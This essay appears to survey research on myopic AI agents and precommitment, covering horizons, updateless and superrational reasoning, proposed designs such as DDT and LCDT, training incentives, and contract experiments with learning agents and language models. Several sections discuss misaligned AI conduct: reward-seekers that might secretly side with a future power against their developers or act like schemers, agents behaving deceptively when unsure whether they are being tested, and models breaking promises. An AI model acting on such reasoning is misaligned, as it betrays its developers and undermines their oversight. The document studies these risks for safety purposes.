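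Their argument is convincing where the horizon limits what the agent can forecast. An investor who ignores the second year only because he can't predict it has good reason to count it once he can. The argument is less convincing for an agent whose horizon limits what it values. In the waiting game, the agent with H = 2 can predict perfectly that the 3/4 at step 3 will tempt its next self, and still give that 3/4 no weight. The prediction leads it to take the 1/2 or give up some reward for a binding device, rather than wait for the larger reward.

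Cohen and Elliott are right that predicting one's own later choices takes a lot of reasoning. To predict its next self, the agent must predict the self after that, and in an endless problem this chain never stops. A deadline makes the chain finite, and *From time-inconsistency to time-consistency for optimal stopping problems* describes how a finite number of reasoning steps turns naive strategies into sophisticated ones. So an agent may have to think much further ahead than it cares about to see why it should bind itself. A program that searches only as far as its horizon would probably behave naively.

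An agent that will change its plan may still have no reason to bind itself. Cohen and Elliott call a plan "dependable" if the agent, judging by today's standards, would like it at least as much with its later revisions as without them. They show that, under certain assumptions, moving-horizon decisions in a simple investment problem are dependable, so an investor in that position has no reason to bind their later choices.

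### Poor foresight gives no taste for commitment

Some agents act short-sightedly only because they predict badly. Gabaix and Laibson (2017) call this "myopia" in *Myopia and Discounting*. Their agents are perfectly patient, but they receive a noisy signal of how good or bad a future event will be, and the signal is noisier the further off the event is. They sensibly adjust each estimate towards the average for events of that type.

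Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who spots a pothole. She would lose 2 by steering round it immediately and 4 by hitting it. But most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and she can't see this one well from a distance. With the paper's numbers, drivers in her position estimate the loss at 1.3 on average, so she stays on course and hits it.

If the variance of the noise is proportional to distance and the average event is worth 0, these agents behave on average as if they divided the value of an event t steps away by 1 + αt, where α is the variance that the noise gains per step divided by the variance of the events' values. Suppose α is 1, and an agent must choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that comes one step later. When the smaller reward is ten steps away, the two seem to be worth about 0.9 and 1.25, so the agent prefers the 15. When the smaller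 reward is available immediately, they seem to be worth 10 and 7.5, so the agent takes the 10.

This looks just like the behaviour of an agent with inconsistent preferences, but Gabaix and Laibson show that their agents would never pay to prevent it. The later self wants the same things as the earlier one and has better information. An outsider who knew the true rewards could see that binding would have helped in this case, but the agent can't tell in advance whether its later view will be the correct one, so it prefers to keep the choice open.

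They also prove that an analyst who fitted a standard discounting model to these agents' choices would find a discount function, even though the agents don't discount. Choices between earlier and later rewards therefore can't show whether an agent undervalues the future or just foresees it poorly. Its response to an offer to remove some of its later options is more informative, and Ericson and Laibson single out the taste for commitment as a difference that researchers can observe directly. But researchers would learn much only if the agent accepted, because a naive agent with a constant horizon and a patient agent with poor foresight would both decline.

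### Why people rarely pay to bind themselves

Almost all the evidence on who will give something up to bind their later choices concerns people. Economists often model people as present-biased, which means that they multiply the value of everything in the future by an extra factor below 1. Suppose the factor is 0.7, and a session of exercise takes effort valued at 8 and later brings a health benefit valued at 10. Today the benefit counts for only 7, so exercising isn't worth the effort. Exercising tomorrow seems worthwhile, because today the person counts tomorrow's effort as 5.6 and the later benefit as 7. So she plans to start tomorrow, and changes her mind when tomorrow comes. If she is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees this change, she should be willing to give up as much as 1.4 today to hold herself to the plan.

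If many people are like this, they should often buy commitment devices, but they rarely do. Gabaix and Laibson can name only a few products, such as personal trainers and apps that block websites, and note that few people use them. Gabaix and Laibson count this in favour of their own theory. Strotz had noticed the same shortage and attributed it to uncertainty, since people who don't know what they will want or be able to do later also want to keep their options open.

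Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, calculated how much uncertainty it takes for a present-biased person to turn down a commitment. In his model, a person has to do an hour-long task once. The effort costs $20 on average but varies from day to day between nothing and $40, and each day of delay costs another $5. The person has a present-bias factor of 0.7, knows it, and can commit for free to doing the task on the first day. She declines because being able to wait for a day when the task is easy is worth more to her than what she expects to lose by procrastinating.

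She would commit with some other numbers, but their range is limited. It narrows if she thinks her factor is 0.85 when it is really 0.7, and it shrinks sharply if the commitment costs $5 to set up. Laibson concludes that present bias often won't lead to commitment, though people may use commitment devices that are free or nearly free.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a free commitment device with a rural bank in the Philippines. They randomly assigned half of 4,001 clients to be offered a new savings account, a quarter to get a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a quarter to get neither. The main analysis covers the 1,777 clients who completed a survey beforehand. The new account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but except in emergencies, clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or a total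 they had chosen.

Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) opened an account. After twelve months, average savings among all clients offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the group that got neither the offer nor a visit. This difference was only 411 pesos, about $8, because most clients started with little in the bank.

The survey had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos immediately and 300 pesos in a month, and then between the same amounts in six and seven months. About 27% were less patient about the immediate choice than the distant one. Women in this group were significantly more likely to open the account. Men showed a similar tendency, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Ashraf and colleagues argue that neither random answers nor uncertainty about the future would explain this link. They think it suggests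 that some people know they will be tempted and plan for it. It is less clear that all 202 people who opened the account did so for that reason. Some may have wanted to keep their savings from relatives who ask for money, which would be commitment against other people rather than against their own later choices.

Over 70% of the clients still turned down a device that was free and only limited their flexibility. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* summarises a later Philippine experiment in which 42% accepted an account with withdrawal restrictions and 27% accepted one with regular instalments. Demand for commitment usually falls away when experimenters charge for it. Laibson cites one study in which commitment was popular when it was free but not at any positive price.

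An AI agent might be able to bind its later choices using almost no resources, which would remove one of the obstacles to precommitting in Laibson's model. It would still lose flexibility, and it would have to predict its later decisions well enough to see that it needed to bind them.

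## Can the way an agent reasons make up for a short horizon?

An agent's horizon determines which rewards it counts, but not how it judges what difference a choice makes. A causal reasoner considers what each action would cause from now on, while an updateless reasoner follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. An agent with a long or short horizon can reason either way.

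### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which the two ways of reasoning lead to different choices. A hitchhiker with no money on him is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver offers him a lift to town if he will pay when they get there. She cares only about the money and is very good at telling whether people will keep their promises. Suppose the lift is worth 10 to the hitchhiker and the fare costs him 1.

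Once in town, a causal reasoner keeps his money, because he has already had the lift and paying wouldn't bring about anything he wants. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert, so he gets nothing. An updateless reasoner asks which policy would have served him best when the driver was judging whether he would pay. A policy of paying yields 10 − 1 = 9 and not paying yields 0, so he would pay, and the driver takes him.

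A causal reasoner can still get the lift if he turns himself into someone who pays before the driver makes up her mind. The change would cause her to give him the lift, so he would give up anything less than 9 to make it. This is why Kokotajlo expects consequentialist AIs to want to make themselves updateless. But if the driver decided last week, after reading a psychologist's report on the hitchhiker, a causal reasoner wouldn't change himself now, because doing so can't alter the report. An updateless agent would pay even then, because the psychologist would have noticed a policy of paying.

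An updateless agent acts as if it were bound whenever others can predict what it will do, so it doesn't need a contract or other commitment device. In the game of Chicken, an updateless driver who expects her opponent to foresee her policy and yield to it will drive straight without first throwing away her steering wheel. If two such drivers meet, they crash. Shortening their horizons wouldn't prevent this, because the whole encounter can fit inside one episode.

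How an agent reasons matters more when the cost and the benefit fall in different episodes. Suppose the hitchhiker is an AI agent whose rewards stop at the end of each episode. If the lift comes in this episode and the fare is due in the next, a causal reasoner gives the fare no weight and would bind its successor to pay. Without that commitment, an updateless successor that knows which episode it is in won't pay, because paying costs it 1 and the benefit of 10 goes to an earlier episode that it doesn't count.

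The successor would pay if it also ignored which episode it was in. It would then be choosing one policy for both episodes, with an equal chance of being in either, and would expect 4.5 from a policy of paying (half of 10 minus half of 1). The calculation is the same if an agent has to spend 1 to bind itself now and the lift comes in the next episode.

| | Causal reasoner | Updateless, but takes its episode as known | Updateless even about its episode |
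|---|---|---|---|
| Lift and fare in the same episode | binds itself in the desert | pays | pays |
| Lift in this episode, fare in the next | binds its successor, which bears the cost | doesn't pay | pays |
| Cost of binding in this episode, lift in the next | doesn't bind itself | doesn't bind itself | binds itself |

So updateless reasoning makes up for a short horizon only in an agent that disregards even which episode it is in. This is a demanding condition, but agents can come to behave the same way by other means.

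### Why similar agents might all leave the button alone

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward for pressing it in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. Each agent's reward therefore depends on its own choice and its predecessor's.

| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| This agent refrains | 0 | −10 |
| This agent presses | 1 | −9 |

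Pressing adds 1 to an agent's payoff whatever its predecessor did, so a causal reasoner presses. If every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9 instead of the 0 it would get if none pressed. This is a prisoner's dilemma between successive agents.

Xu and Hubinger think that agents which care only about their own episode might still refrain. An agent and its predecessor run nearly the same program, so they probably reason alike. The agent can therefore infer that its predecessor refrained if it decides to refrain itself, and pressed if it decides to press. It then compares a reward of 0 for refraining with −9 for pressing. Treating one's own choice as a sign of what similar agents choose is known as superrationality. Each agent refrains because doing so implies a higher reward for itself, not because it is giving up reward for a later agent.

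Precommitment can have the same structure. Suppose an agent can pay 1 to lock its prices, which would win concessions worth 10 in the next episode. Paying for the lock is like leaving the button alone, since it costs the present agent 1 and makes its successor better off by 10. Agents that reason this way would keep buying locks even though they don't care about their successors.

By this reasoning, refraining is better if it makes the agent more than ten percentage points more confident that its predecessor refrained too. An agent whose confidence rises that much would leave the button alone even if its predecessor were a noticeably different version of the program.

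The argument fails, though, if the agent can see before choosing whether the 10 has gone. Its choice is then no longer evidence of anything, and it should press. Only an updateless agent would still refrain after looking.

Knowing the episode number is just as damaging. An agent that knows it is in the first episode has no predecessor, so it presses. The agent in the second episode can work this out, so it presses too, and so does every later agent. This is like the chain-store paradox, except that the reasoning starts from the first episode instead of the last. Xu and Hubinger's agents avoid this because they think they probably have predecessors but don't know how many.

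Even if superrational reasoning is sound, developers may never get agents that use it. A commenter on the post argues that the usual training methods, which strengthen whichever actions earned more reward in their own episode, would teach reward-seeking agents to press the button. This argument is strong if training includes situations like the button, but otherwise training would have no chance to correct the reasoning. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026), Woodruff and Mallen observe that current training mostly keeps episodes separate, though they expect this to change as developers train several copies of a model to work together. An agent could also adopt superrational reasoning after training, when nothing would discourage it.

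### When an agent doesn't know which episode it is in

Xu and Hubinger also change the button so that it takes 10 from every agent after episode 1,000, including one that presses it. An agent that knows it is in episode 5 presses. An agent that can't tell which episode it is in must assign some probability p to being past episode 1,000. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p, so the agent refrains when p is above 10%. Because an agent past episode 1,000 would be hurt by its own press, a causal reasoner can accept this argument without believing anything about similar agents.

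Another of their examples does not involve time. Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the rules swap their actions, so that each gets the reward for what the other did. If the other player cooperates, defecting averages 0.5, which is less than the 1 from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating averages 0.5 and defecting still gets −1. Both therefore cooperate, although each cares only about its own reward. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does as long as the chance of a swap is above one third.

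Xu and Hubinger's third case resembles the hitchhiker with the fare due in a later episode. An agent finds two buttons. One ends the environment and gives the agent 1. The other takes 1 from the agent and gives its predecessor 10. A short-sighted agent would seem to do better by taking the 1, but it may choose the second button if it values existing. It might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist, in which case choosing that button makes it more likely to exist. Xu and Hubinger add that the predecessor may not need a full simulation, because it could reason about what its successor would do.

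It is unclear how often a real AI system would be this unsure of its situation. A model that knows the date, the task and its own version number has little reason to wonder whether it is in episode 5 or episode 5,000. It may still be unsure whether it is in training or in use, since developers deliberately make tests look like real work. Xu and Hubinger worry that such an agent would behave deceptively because doing so might pay off.

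### A decision theory that is dumb on purpose

Xu and Hubinger put most of these problems down to the agent being "too smart", and suggest designing one that can't reason in these ways, an idea they call dumb decision theory (DDT). A DDT agent always defects against copies of itself. It cheats on acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate and that each act on a prediction of the other. It never doubts who or where it is, and never gives up reward because of how someone predicted it would behave. It never turns itself into another kind of agent or builds one.

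Xu and Hubinger say that DDT agents are "unable to precommit", because a DDT agent would promise the driver her fare and then not pay. They regard this as a different kind of myopia from a short time horizon, since it limits how the agent reasons rather than which rewards it counts.

In their view, ordinary causal reasoning already meets most of these requirements. An agent that reasons this way defects against copies of itself, cheats on acausal trades and ignores predictions that others have already made, and it may also avoid doubts about its own identity. But causal reasoning fails the ban on self-modification. Causal agents do worse than updateless ones in many situations, and an agent that sees such a situation coming has a reason to change itself, as the hitchhiker does while the driver is deciding.

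That failure depends on the horizon, which Xu and Hubinger don't discuss at this point. The hitchhiker changes himself because the lift comes soon enough for him to count it. In the button game, a causal reasoner that counts only its own episode would lose 1 by becoming an agent that refrains, and its successor would get the benefit, so it has no reason to change. A short horizon therefore partly achieves what the ban is meant to achieve. The remaining temptation comes from predictions and rewards within a single episode, and longer episodes will contain more of them.

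A ban on self-modification would also leave the agent free to throw out its steering wheel, because that changes the car, not the agent. A causal reasoner values the effect on the other driver as it would any other effect of its actions. A smart contract is harder to classify. One could call it a tool or a simple agent that keeps its promises, and a DDT agent isn't allowed to build such an agent.

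Commenters on the post doubted that anyone could build such an agent. One thought it would be about as hard as making the agent share human goals. The same commenter pointed out that an agent certain about where it is could still be certain that it is in a simulation, so developers would have to give it one very specific belief about its origins. Someone replied that DDT could be thought of as a different design rather than a handicap. A DDT agent would think that agents who trade with others they can't talk to are throwing reward away. The person who replied admitted, however, that updateless agents would in fact earn more in the situations agents actually meet. This is awkward for a design that is supposed to stay as it is, because an agent clever enough to notice the difference would want to change.

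### Ignoring one's influence on others

LCDT, a variant of causal decision theory, goes further than DDT in one respect. An LCDT agent predicts what other agents, including its own later selves, will do, then assumes that its action can't change those predictions. It still expects its actions to affect the rest of the world. LCDT is meant to rule out deception, since an agent that believes it can't influence its overseer sees no point in deceiving them.

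The assumption also removes the usual reason to precommit. Suppose driver A in Chicken is considering throwing out the steering wheel. An ordinary causal reasoner sees that B will notice and swerve, which gives A a payoff of 4. An LCDT agent holds its prediction of B fixed, so throwing out the wheel never looks better than keeping it. If the agent thinks B has an 80% chance of swerving, it expects 3.2 from going straight and 2.6 from swerving. It would go straight anyway, so throwing out the wheel gains it nothing. If it thinks the chance is 20%, it expects 0.8 from going straight and 1.4 from swerving, so throwing out the wheel would lose it 0.6.

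A longer horizon doesn't give an LCDT agent a reason to bind itself. The agent believes that it can't make the other side back down, so it expects no gain from doing so, whether the concession would come at the next step or in a hundred years. But an agent that counts only the next two steps will still bind itself if a rival can yield at once.

The result depends on what the agent recognises as another agent. If it saw a competitor's pricing software as a machine, like a thermostat, it would expect the software to respond to a price lock and might well pay for one. It might also bind its own future by setting up a machine to act automatically, since the machine's behaviour wouldn't depend on a later self's decision. An LCDT agent would also see no point in harmless influence, such as warning a colleague about a mistake, because it assumes the colleague will do the same thing either way.

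One critic objected to calling LCDT myopic, because an LCDT agent still plans for its effects on the future and only leaves out those that pass through other agents. A supporter replied that the aim was to make the agent just short-sighted enough to prevent deception, and suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" as better names. The critic still thought "myopia" misleading, and where precommitment is concerned, the critic is right. An LCDT agent could spend thirty years building a factory for its output without ever considering that the factory might scare off a competitor. LCDT is closer to what Demski described, where each player takes the others' behaviour as fixed, than to a limit on how far ahead an agent looks.

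### Rewards paid out long afterwards

Whoever controls an episode's rewards can in principle add to them years after the episode ends. An agent that cares only about the present episode could therefore have a reason to care about who will control its rewards later.

The argument concerns reward-seekers. OpenAI describes reward-seeking as a model's habit of imagining its grader and fitting its behaviour to what it believes the grader will reward. Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote about the subject in a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) later gave a shorter account.

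The argument starts with how easy it is to give such an agent what it wants. Raising the recorded reward for a past action takes almost no resources, so whoever ends up in power, whether a person, a company or another AI, can easily reward the AIs that helped. An AI that expects this may start helping the likely winner now, even against its own developers, without receiving any message or offer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that reward-seekers that do count such delayed rewards might behave just like schemers, meaning AIs that hide long-term goals of their own. Such a reward-seeker might give up an option today, such as its ability to report a rival's wrongdoing, for a reward it expects decades later.

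The winner could also use simulations instead of late rewards. It could run many copies of the AI's present situation and reward the copies that side with it. An AI that knew of this plan would have to consider that it might be one of the copies, in which case the reward would come immediately from its point of view. The modified button creates the same uncertainty, but here somebody has created it on purpose. Suppose the AI gets 1 for serving its developers if its situation is real, and 10 for serving the future winner if it is simulated. It then does better by serving the winner if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven. The winner can lower that threshold by offering a larger reward, which would use few of its resources.

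The weak point is the winner's motive for rewarding the AI. When the time comes to give the reward, the winner has already received the AI's help, like the hitchhiker who has reached town. A causal reasoner in that position gives nothing, however little it would have to give up. The reward is more plausible if it takes little from the winner, but the winner still needs a reason to give it. It might want a reputation for rewarding help so that others will help it in the future, or it might be updateless. If an AI expects several possible winners to reward opposite actions, their incentives may roughly cancel out.

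The AI also has to count the late payment as reward. Redwood Research notes that many reward-seekers would probably be short-sighted in calendar time, because their rewards in training came only from fairly immediate consequences. Such an agent would ignore a payment due in ten years even if it were formally part of the current episode, although it might still respond to the simulations. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker pursues once it is in use and no longer being trained. Mallen calls the argument plausible but "quite uncertain", and it is based on reasoning rather than experiments with AI systems.

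Redwood Research suggests that developers could give the AI most of the reward it wants for as long as it appears to behave well, which would leave less for anyone else to offer. They could also watch its written reasoning for signs that it is considering other people's incentives. A more elaborate idea is to train several copies of the AI in situations that look identical, with different people designing the reward for each, and to deploy only the copy that trained on the developers' reward. This is meant to produce an AI that responds only to its developers' incentives. Like DDT, it relies on training an agent to disregard something that could earn it more, and the agent may eventually notice what it is missing.

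## Does training on short episodes teach agents to commit?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and the training method makes an action more likely if higher reward follows it. Developers don't usually tell the agent how far ahead to look or how to reason about its rivals, so whether it learns to precommit depends on which later rewards the method credits to that action.

### How a binding move gets credit

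Policy-gradient methods strengthen an action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Redwood Research writes the return on an action at step t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The sum stops at the end of the episode. Most methods also subtract an average return, so an action becomes more likely only if the return that follows it is above that average.

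Within an episode, this kind of training can value delayed rewards as much as immediate ones. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), developers who train language-model agents on tasks with checkable answers typically give one reward at the end and set the discount factor γ to 1. Every action in the episode then has the same return, so a promise at step 1 gets as much credit for a success at step 500 as the final step does.

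The selling program can spend 0.5 to lock its minimum price, and it gains 1 when a buyer gives in. If the buyer gives in at the next step of the same episode, the return on locking is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 with γ = 1. Not locking returns 0, so training makes locking more likely. If the buyer gives in only after the episode has ended, the return on locking is −0.5, and training makes locking less likely. The program still receives the 1 in the next episode, but the method credits it to what the program does in that episode. The program gets this reward whether or not it locks again, so the reward doesn't favour either choice.

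Even when the gain comes in time, training can strengthen only moves that the agent tries. Suppose a single adjustable number sets the seller's probability p of locking, through the usual logistic formula. The average push towards locking is then proportional to p(1 − p). A seller that initially locks in one episode out of a hundred gets a push about 25 times weaker than one that locks in half of them, and a seller that never locks gets none. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly says that many current models probably finish training without learning some ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Language models are trained on text about ultimatums and burnt bridges, so they are probably more likely to try a binding move than a program that starts with random actions.

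The buyer also has to notice the lock and respond to it. If the buyer gives in with probability b, the return on locking averages b − 0.5, so training strengthens locking only when b is above one half. A buyer that is still learning may start well below that. It needs to meet many locks before it learns that holding out is useless, and until then each lock loses the seller money on average, so the seller may well stop locking first. A buyer and seller that are both still learning can therefore miss a profitable commitment, while a seller that trains against experienced buyers finds it easily.

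### When later rewards leak back

The case in which the gain arrives an episode late seems clear: training should discourage the lock. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a boundary of this kind holds. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
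|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowered the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raised its next reward by 1, like the price lock, whose benefit comes an episode late. The discount factor was 0, so each step was in effect its own episode, and the agent would be expected to learn to defect. It almost always learned to do so when trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

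Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and discount factor stayed the same.

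The table shows why. Whenever the method compares the learners, a steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector scores −1/2. Either could gain 1/2 at that moment by defecting, but the method copies whole learners, and cooperators score higher.

A defector gains at first. In one of the paper's examples, five learners are cooperating and scoring 0, and the method compares them at every step. One switches to defecting, scores 1/2, and the method copies it over a second learner. At the next step the new copy scores 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector scores −1/2. If the method now copies the new defector over the original, both will score −1/2 a step later, while the three cooperators still score 0. The method then starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

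Krueger and colleagues suspected two separate causes and tested each. One is that the comparison covers a longer stretch of time than the learner does. They replaced the copying with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over one or more steps, and cooperation appeared only when it covered more than one. The other is that a learner's behaviour is correlated over time, so a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and is collecting the benefit. A superrational agent in the button game infers the same thing about its predecessor, but here no agent has to reason.

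Another experiment tested correlation by itself using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. There was no population, and the discount factor was again 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour. While the agent is cooperating, an occasional defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once it switches, repeated defection earns −1/2 and lowers the estimate again. But these runs used a contrived start, in which the agent had a made-up memory of defecting and losing 1/2, and the first round treated it as having just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

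Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. With swapping, the Q-learners no longer cooperated most of the time. Cooperation in the populations fell to nearly zero, although it still reached 20% with 10 learners and comparisons at every step. Swapping didn't help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training changed readers' interests faster and further.

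These games were tiny and had no rival, so they don't show agents learning to threaten anyone. They do show how a price lock that pays off an episode late could survive training if developers just kept the sellers with the best results over many episodes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes AI companies doing something similar when they test a model, decide whether to release it and adjust its training. The companies compare far fewer candidates than Krueger and colleagues did, and much less often, so this pressure is probably weak compared with the training itself.

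Researchers have since looked for ways to control what training can reward. MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, bases the reward for each step partly on a patient overseer's approval. Under MONA, the price lock scores −0.5 plus whatever the overseer thinks it will be worth. If the overseer can't see what the lock is for, training discourages it, even if it would have been worthwhile. But MONA wouldn't stop leaks if developers also selected among whole agents based on their long-run results.

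### When rivals predict what the agent will do

In a game of chicken, a driver has no need to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver already knows he will go straight. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines whether training can produce this kind of commitment when others respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions.

Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving performs better because it causes fewer accidents. The developers then deploy a fleet of careful cars. People learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off, so journeys take much longer than the trial suggested.

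Bell and colleagues studied learners that, like Q-learning, estimate the value of each action. They proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that others already expect that policy.

The condition rules out some valuable commitments. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. In the paper's version, the closed box holds 10 if full and 0 if empty, and the open box holds 5. An agent that always takes only the closed box gets 10, and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But taking both is better by 5 whatever the predictor expects, so the learner can settle only on taking both, even though that policy gets less.

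In Chicken, by contrast, always going straight and always swerving are both ratifiable if the other driver foresees the learner's policy and best-responds to it. With the payoffs used earlier, if the learner always goes straight, the other driver swerves, and the learner gets 4 for going straight but would get 3 for swerving. If the learner always swerves, the other driver goes straight, and the learner gets 1 for swerving but would get 0 for going straight. A learner that starts out going straight more than half the time will tend to end up winning every encounter, and one that starts below half will tend to end up like the careful cars. Neither learner needs to look beyond a single round, so short episodes don't prevent an agent from learning to bully.

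Threats are harder to learn, because an agent has to carry them out when they fail to deter. If the chain store treats each town as a separate episode and competitors foresee its policy, being known to fight keeps everyone out and earns the chain 5 per town. But if a few competitors enter anyway, by mistake or to experiment, the chain gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so training teaches it to share. The theorem covers only situations that keep recurring, so a threat that nobody ever tests could survive training.

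Bell and colleagues proved that a learner that stops exploring need only meet a weaker condition. Any policy of always taking the same action meets it, including always taking one box. Such an agent could keep a commitment it happened to start with, but training wouldn't lead it to make one. They also found cases in which learners never settle on any policy.

A visible commitment device changes the result, because buying it is a separate action whose value the agent can learn. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can pay 1, before the predictor fills the box, for a machine that removes its option of taking both. It gets 9 when it buys the machine and 5 when it doesn't, so it learns to buy. It would learn to pay anything up to 5. Bell and colleagues' example doesn't include the machine, but adding it shows why ordinary training can teach an agent to remove its own options in games where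 it can't teach the agent to commit while those options remain open.

Some newer methods also try to teach commitment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes the player who commits first as an outer loop. That player's strategy changes slowly, the other player adapts to it, and the method scores the strategy by the result. Opponent-shaping methods approximate the part of an agent's payoff that comes through its rival's response, which ordinary training leaves out. An agent trained this way could discover the advantage of being predictably stubborn, but it would do so because its developers chose a method that looks for such advantages.

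### What agents do when someone offers them a contract

Most experiments on commitment give learning agents a way to commit and test whether they use it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes agents that can sign contracts to transfer reward between them. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. One possible contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5. A lone defector and a lone cooperator then each get −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players expect −2 without the contract and −1 with it, so both have reason to sign, even if they care only about this round.

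Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome gives the group the highest total reward. The proof requires that only one agent proposes a contract and that any other agent can veto it. The proposer takes the whole gain, and the others end up exactly as well off as they would have been without a contract. The result may not hold if two or more agents can make proposals, because an agent may try to improve its position before a rival makes an offer.

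They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary training method with contracts reached the best joint outcome at every group size, while agents without contracts learned to defect. A harder game, Cleanup, lasts 1,000 steps per episode. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody clears rubbish from a river, and clearing it earns no reward. The contract rewards the cleaner for each piece removed. With four or eight agents, ordinary training did much worse.

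The likely reason is that agents can't tell what a contract is worth until the group has learned to act under it. Christoffersen and colleagues addressed this by training agents under randomly chosen contracts for the first nine tenths of training. They then froze that behaviour and taught the agents which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex games, this method almost always did at least as well as a central controller choosing everyone's actions. So even within a single episode, agents may need help to learn what a commitment is worth.

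In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had agents promise actions instead of payments. At each step, every agent announces what it plans to do, sees the others' plans and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the plans. If any agent refuses, all are free to act as they like. The commitment lasts one step, so in a prisoner's dilemma even an agent with a horizon of 1 has reason to use it. During training, each agent works out how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit. These agents learned faster and received higher rewards than agents trained independently, and they also outperformed agents that used payment contracts or a mediator.

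In both experiments, no one is bound until the other side agrees, whereas a driver playing chicken can throw out the steering wheel without anyone's consent. Zhu and colleagues point out that binding oneself alone can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since a player bound to cooperate is easy to exploit. These results are therefore good evidence that learning agents will use commitments to make deals, but weak evidence that they will use them to dictate terms.

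Tests with language models mostly have the same limitation. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, the models could negotiate for up to eight turns and then refuse to sign. They accepted 86% of contracts on average, with Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest at 67%. One version let players promise each other points for reaching the goal. On boards where one player could finish alone, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one side, and 74% did for the Qwen models. When the stronger player on such boards said "take it or leave it", it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. That player was using Schelling's tactic only verbally, since nothing prevented it from making another offer.

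In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the models wrote the contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winner. The researchers also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models earned most. Over 1,000 rounds, average cooperation rose from 80% to almost 100% with contracts, and from 59% to 99% with repeated play. With no device, it fell from 7% to 2%. As in population-based training, selection acted on whole agents, but here the models that used the devices well became more common without any model learning.

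A language model can also bind itself by promising performance pay, as an employer does. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models playing the employer chose among enforceable incentive contracts, bonuses and trust. The models preferred enforceable contracts, and their choices were closer to game theory's predictions when they deliberated more.

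Models vary widely in how often they keep promises that nobody enforces. *When Agents Lie* (2026) records how often groups of identical models broke their commitments over ten rounds. In a public-goods game, where players decide how much to give to a common pot, GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, they broke at least 90% in every round. Llama agents broke 98% in the restaurant game but only 10% in one about overusing a shared resource. A short horizon alone wouldn't explain why the rates differ so much between games, or why promise-keeping would improve as the end approaches.

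Other tests specify the commitment in the prompt. In some *GT-HarmBench* (2026) scenarios, the other party has signed a binding legal agreement, with heavy penalties, to act in a certain way. These scenarios test how a model responds to the other party's commitment, but give it no chance to commit first.

| Experiment | What the agents decided | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Christoffersen and colleagues | whether to sign, and the size of the payment | the form of the contract, the choice of proposer, enforcement |
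| Zhu and colleagues | what to propose, and whether to commit | the commitment stage, the need for unanimity, enforcement |
| Wyse and colleagues | the terms, and whether to sign | the types of contract, the judge, enforcement |
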